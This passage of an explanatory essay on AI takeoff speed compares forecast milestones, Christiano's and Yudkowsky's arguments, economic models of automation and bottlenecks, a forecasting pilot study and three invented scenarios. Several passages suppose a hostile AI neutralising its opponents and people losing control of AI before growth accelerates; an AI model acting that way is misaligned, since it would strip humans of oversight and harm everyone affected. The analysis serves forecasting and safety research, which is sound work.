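| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, unless it arrives at once (15% chance) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The first multiplier is only 5 because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next, even though coding becomes roughly 100 times as fast. The later values rely heavily on intuition and on surveys of researchers about hypothetical situations. The 80% interval for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

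In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it forecasts that AI will speed up research less before that point. In some of its simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until companies add more computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. The model's three-year figure was 43%, which Lifland raised mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

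### The argument that output rises first

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff starts from the observation that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before they build the best one. If the worse version is nearly as useful, it will already have a large economic effect. Competition makes this more likely. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, six months earlier another company would have had good reason to spend $5 billion on one that could transform much of the economy. Christiano thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

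The argument therefore holds only if weaker AI comes first, it is valuable, and companies have time to use it before something much better replaces it. Yudkowsky accepts the first condition but doubts the other two. He notes that chimpanzees have almost all the brain machinery that humans have, yet far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers make AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point, because the example still shows that a small change in design can greatly widen what a mind can do.

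Yudkowsky also argues that self-improvement has a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, a thousand generations shrink the reaction to 37% of its original size. If the factor is 1.001, a thousand generations multiply the reaction by 2.7, and ten thousand multiply it by about 22,000. An AI slightly below the point at which progress sustains itself might therefore be a poor guide to an AI slightly above it. Whether the economy gets any warning then depends on how long AI stays just below that point, and the analogy provides no estimate of that time.

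The evidence up to late 2026 favours Christiano on usefulness, since people already use AI widely even though it still cannot do many ordinary jobs. The evidence on deployment is better for Yudkowsky, who expects regulation and institutional habits to keep intermediate AI from doubling the economy. A vaccine that takes a day to design still has to go through trials and approval, so designing it in an hour would save almost no time. Christiano expects such delays to shrink as AI improves, but most American firms still use AI lightly.

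#### How fast AI's share of the economy grows

Even if AI improves gradually and companies adopt it promptly, its effect on total output can appear suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. While the AI-driven part is tiny, even very fast growth there hardly changes the total.

A reply to the post quantifies this for the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI's growth from about 1% to 100% of human output nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, takeoff is fast.

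AI companies' revenue has been growing faster than that. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. The table extends this trend, assuming that AI sales replace nothing else and that the rest of the world economy grows by 3% a year from $115 trillion in 2025.

| Year | AI revenue at year's end | Growth in world output |
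|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion | 4% |
| 2029 | $5.7 trillion | 6% |
| 2030 | $23 trillion | 16% |
| 2031 | $95 trillion | 48% |
| 2032 | $390 trillion | 128% |

In this example, output rises by 90% in the four years to the end of 2031 and then more than doubles in 2032, so the takeoff only just counts as fast. World growth would still look normal in 2028, four years before the economy doubled in a single year. The trend will probably not last that long, since every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off. But the example shows that low growth today is consistent with both a slow and a fast takeoff.

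### The argument that research accelerates first

AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish training it, on work that is mostly digital, without waiting for a regulator or persuading anyone outside the company. A hospital or a building firm might take years to adopt the same model. If AI speeds up research, several better models could arrive before most of the economy has adapted to the first.

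Yudkowsky's version is extreme. In 2021 he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. His forecast assumes that AI can become overwhelmingly powerful without years of commercial use first, and that it will then turn against people. Someone can accept that research will accelerate before the economy does without accepting either assumption.

Kokotajlo's more moderate argument against relying on GDP is that the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce AI's risks, could come before growth accelerates. He cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. Yet gross world product (GWP) was still on its old trend, and its growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850, at least a century after the balance of power had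 changed.

The precedent shows that power can shift long before growth does, though Kokotajlo warns against relying on it. The conquests took centuries, and ships and guns did not go on to produce most of the world's goods, whereas advanced AI might. Christiano remained unconvinced because he expects AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier products did. He thinks companies could therefore deploy each generation and speed up the economy before a substantially better one existed.

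Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by what people can do about it. He asks whether AI gives clear warnings, whether the people in charge understand the risk, whether many different systems and groups share power, and how strange the world becomes before the point of no return. These conditions matter more to safety than a growth rate, but they are much harder to measure. Using them can also lead to a different conclusion from Christiano's test. If products take years to reach the market while a hostile AI needs only months to neutralise its opponents, people might see AI improve gradually for years and still lose control before output accelerates.

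The need for revenue to pay for chips limits how long research can stay ahead of the economy, but it does not prevent research from accelerating first. Investors who expect large profits can pay for chips before customer revenue arrives, and better software can speed up research on chips that a company already owns.

So far, research has accelerated first. AI has probably had little effect on American productivity, while METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This shows that a company can double its research speed without a clear effect on national statistics, but it does not refute Christiano, whose test concerns the order of two much larger changes in output.

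Trammell and Korinek draw a similar conclusion about what comes next. If automated research leads to a near-sudden transformation, economic indicators should give very little advance warning, so their current stability neither rules out such a transformation nor supports predicting one. Tests of research speed are more useful, because anyone who expects an imminent research-led takeoff must also expect those tests to show an acceleration first.

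### Research ten times as fast, output almost unchanged

A tenfold speedup in AI research may have little effect on output at first. For example, a hypothetical country produces $30 trillion a year and normally grows by 2% a year, of which one percentage point comes from total factor productivity (TFP). Its companies spend $150 billion a year on AI research, or 0.5% of output. On 1 January, a new system makes this research ten times as fast while the budget stays the same.

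Statisticians usually value companies' in-house research at cost, which is still $150 billion, so the extra research adds nothing to GDP directly. It changes GDP only when someone uses the results.

The first greatly improved product goes on sale in July. By December, firms use it for tasks that make up 4% of all costs in the economy, and this share averages 1% over the year. If the product makes those tasks 25% cheaper, the gain is 1% × 25% = 0.25% of output, or $75 billion. Growth that year is 2.25% instead of 2%, and TFP growth is 1.25%. Later revisions to the figures could easily be as large as this increase.

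In the second year, firms use AI for tasks that average 10% of costs and cut the cost of each by 40%. The total gain reaches 4%, up 3.75 points from the year before. Output growth rises to about 5.75%, still far below 19%. TFP growth rises to 4.75%, which passes a threshold of three times the normal rate. By then AI research has made as much progress as it would have in twenty years at the old pace, and government statistics cover one year of unusual growth.

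The result depends on adoption taking time and on research being a small part of the economy, and it leaves out any boom in data-centre construction.

### Models of automation and weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model that explains how an economy can automate most of its work without growing any faster. Trammell and Korinek set out a version in which output requires many tasks and none can fully replace another. Machines can do a share *b* of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. With enough machines, output is:

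output = [(A × K)^ρ + (B × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where B = (1 − b)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

*K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* are their respective productivities. The exponent ρ is negative because the tasks complement one another. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, ρ is −1 and *B* = 1 / (1 − *b*)², where 1 − *b* is the share of tasks that only humans can do. Whenever that share halves, people can concentrate on half as many tasks, and each worker becomes four times as productive.

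Growth therefore depends on how fast firms automate the remaining human tasks. If they automate 1% of those tasks each year, *B* grows by about 2% a year, whether people still do half of all tasks or a hundredth. That is close to the long-run growth of output per head in rich countries. Firms would have to automate about 8% of the remaining tasks each year to raise *B* by 19% a year, and about 12% to raise it by 30%. Capital would have to grow fast enough to keep up.

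A threshold on the share of tasks that AI can do would thus be a poor guide to growth. The share can also mislead because people invent new tasks. Trammell and Korinek warn that the share of today's work that AI can do may greatly understate the distance to full automation. But once machines have every ability that people have, they can do the new tasks too, so inventing tasks no longer delays full automation.

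*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, examines how long the slowest tasks, or "weak links", can hold back growth. If machines already do tasks that account for a tenth of spending, and those machines become infinitely productive, output rises to 1 / (1 − 0.1) times its original level, a gain of about 11%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. Output then stops rising because the other tasks are no faster than before. If the automated tasks account for 2% of spending, the gain is about 2%.

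A model fitted to past American growth lets automation speed up both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. Between those dates, automation adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, far too little for output to double in four years. However, the forecast relies on past data, and no past automation came from machines that could learn most kinds of work.

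#### Feedback between sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a very different result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by looking at how sectors help one another. Progress in one field of research can speed up research in others (a technological feedback loop), and higher output pays for more research (an economic feedback loop). Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

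Sectors can accelerate together even when none would alone, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software in the next round. On its own, this process dies out, with gains of 0.8%, 0.64%, 0.51% and so on. Now suppose that each 1% gain in software also improves hardware by 0.4% in the next round, and that each 1% gain in hardware improves software by 0.6% but doesn't lead directly to further hardware gains. The software gains become 0.80%, 0.88%, 0.90% and 0.93%, and they keep rising.

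In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations go to infinity. Real output cannot do this, but the simulation suggests that a little automation elsewhere can be enough for growth to accelerate sharply once AI does all the software research. A feedback loop in software that is too weak to sustain itself would therefore not rule out a fast takeoff.

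Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is over this condition. In both models, slow tasks can limit the gains from fast ones. If people keep a set of essential tasks for decades, those tasks hold growth down, but if the set shrinks by a tenth or more each year, they limit growth much less. The history of steam and computing suggests slow change, while recent AI progress suggests faster change, at least in software. Nobody has yet measured how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks across a whole economy.

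Faster research could also fail to raise growth if it makes inventions less profitable. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which companies invent things to earn a temporary monopoly. If inventions come faster, each one becomes obsolete sooner and earns less, so companies have less reason to invest. In one version, automating one stage of research lowers overall growth because it makes the other stage less profitable. This effect would probably be weaker in AI itself, where companies seem willing to spend heavily to stay ahead for a few months.

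Adding researchers may also eventually stop speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual assumption that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. For example, if progress could never go more than 10 times as fast as today, 10 times the researchers might make it 5 times as fast and 100 times the researchers 9 times as fast. Another thousandfold increase would add almost nothing. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable, but a limit of this kind could delay it.

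### What forecasters expected from a threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that asked separately about research and its wider effects. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting other events.

The study defined a threefold acceleration as effective computing power growing by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The AI experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%.

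The groups' forecasts moved closer together when they assumed certain test results. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Success on RE-Bench, a set of roughly day-long research tasks, would have given them little new information because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

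The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would happen outside AI companies. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the AI experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but they still disagreed. The AI experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

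The medians mean little because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Better evidence about research would not have settled their argument about the economy, because whether fast research transforms output also depends on adoption, factories and energy.

The acceleration the study described may be closer than those probabilities suggest. The study's baseline ends at the start of 2024, just before Epoch AI's capability index began to rise 1.9 times as fast. METR later estimated a further speedup since October 2025, of about 2 times at Anthropic and 1.4 times across all developers. Multiplying the two steps gives 2.7 to 3.8 times the earlier pace. The comparison is rough, because an index is not the same as effective computing power, and the faster pace would have to last for two years. But if it continues, the threefold acceleration could occur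 while world output is still growing at its usual rate.

### Three orders of crossing

The order in which the world crosses these thresholds depends on how research and adoption interact. The three invented scenarios below all start in late 2026, with a leading company improving its models about twice as fast as before. They use OpenAI's fivefold speedup as the research threshold, a tripling of TFP growth to 3% as the productivity threshold, and 30% growth in GWP as the output threshold.

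In the gradual scenario, a shortage of chips for experiments keeps research from speeding up much, while firms steadily reorganise around AI. TFP growth passes 3% in 2030, when the world economy grows by 7%. Economic growth then rises to 14% in 2032, 19% in 2033, 25% in 2034 and 32% in 2035. Research reaches five times its 2024 pace in 2032, partly because a richer economy can afford more chips.

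In the research-led scenario, AI takes over nearly all research at one company in 2028, and research there passes five times its 2024 pace. The world economy grows 3% that year and 4% the next. Growth reaches 8% in 2030, as AI takes over office work, and 35% in 2031, as robots begin to build factories and more robots. World output more than doubles in 2032.

In the stalled scenario, research at the leading company also speeds up, reaching three times its 2024 pace in 2028. But the remaining human research tasks prove hard to automate, experiments need more and more chips, and the pace falls. Firms continue to adopt existing AI. TFP growth reaches 2% for a few years, and world economic growth peaks at 5%.

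| | Gradual | Research-led | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at 5 times its 2024 pace | 2032 | 2028 | Never |
| TFP growth of 3% | 2030 | 2030 | Never |
| GWP growth of 30% | 2035 | 2031 | Never |
| Christiano's test | Slow | Fast | No takeoff |

Productivity passes its threshold in the same year in the gradual and research-led scenarios. Governments then have five years before growth reaches 30% in the gradual scenario, but only one year in the research-led scenario, and they spend part of that year waiting for the productivity figures. If people lost control of AI in 2030, output might never reach its threshold.

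The pace of research gives the earliest signal in the research-led scenario, but a lower research threshold would also produce a false alarm in the stalled scenario. A trigger set at three times the 2024 pace would go off in both, and in 2028 nobody could be sure which was under way. In the gradual scenario, a government that watched only research would respond two years after productivity had changed.

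Economic statistics other than GDP could help tell the research-led and stalled scenarios apart. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed checking whether capital has begun to replace labour more easily, whether its share of income is rising, and whether information technology makes up a rapidly growing share of capital. Trammell and Korinek report that an update of these tests to 2025 found no sign of the changes that should precede explosive growth, and little sign of them in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. Machines have to be built before they can double output, so orders for robots, power plants and chip-making equipment should surge before output growth reaches 30%, even if research had sped up years earlier.
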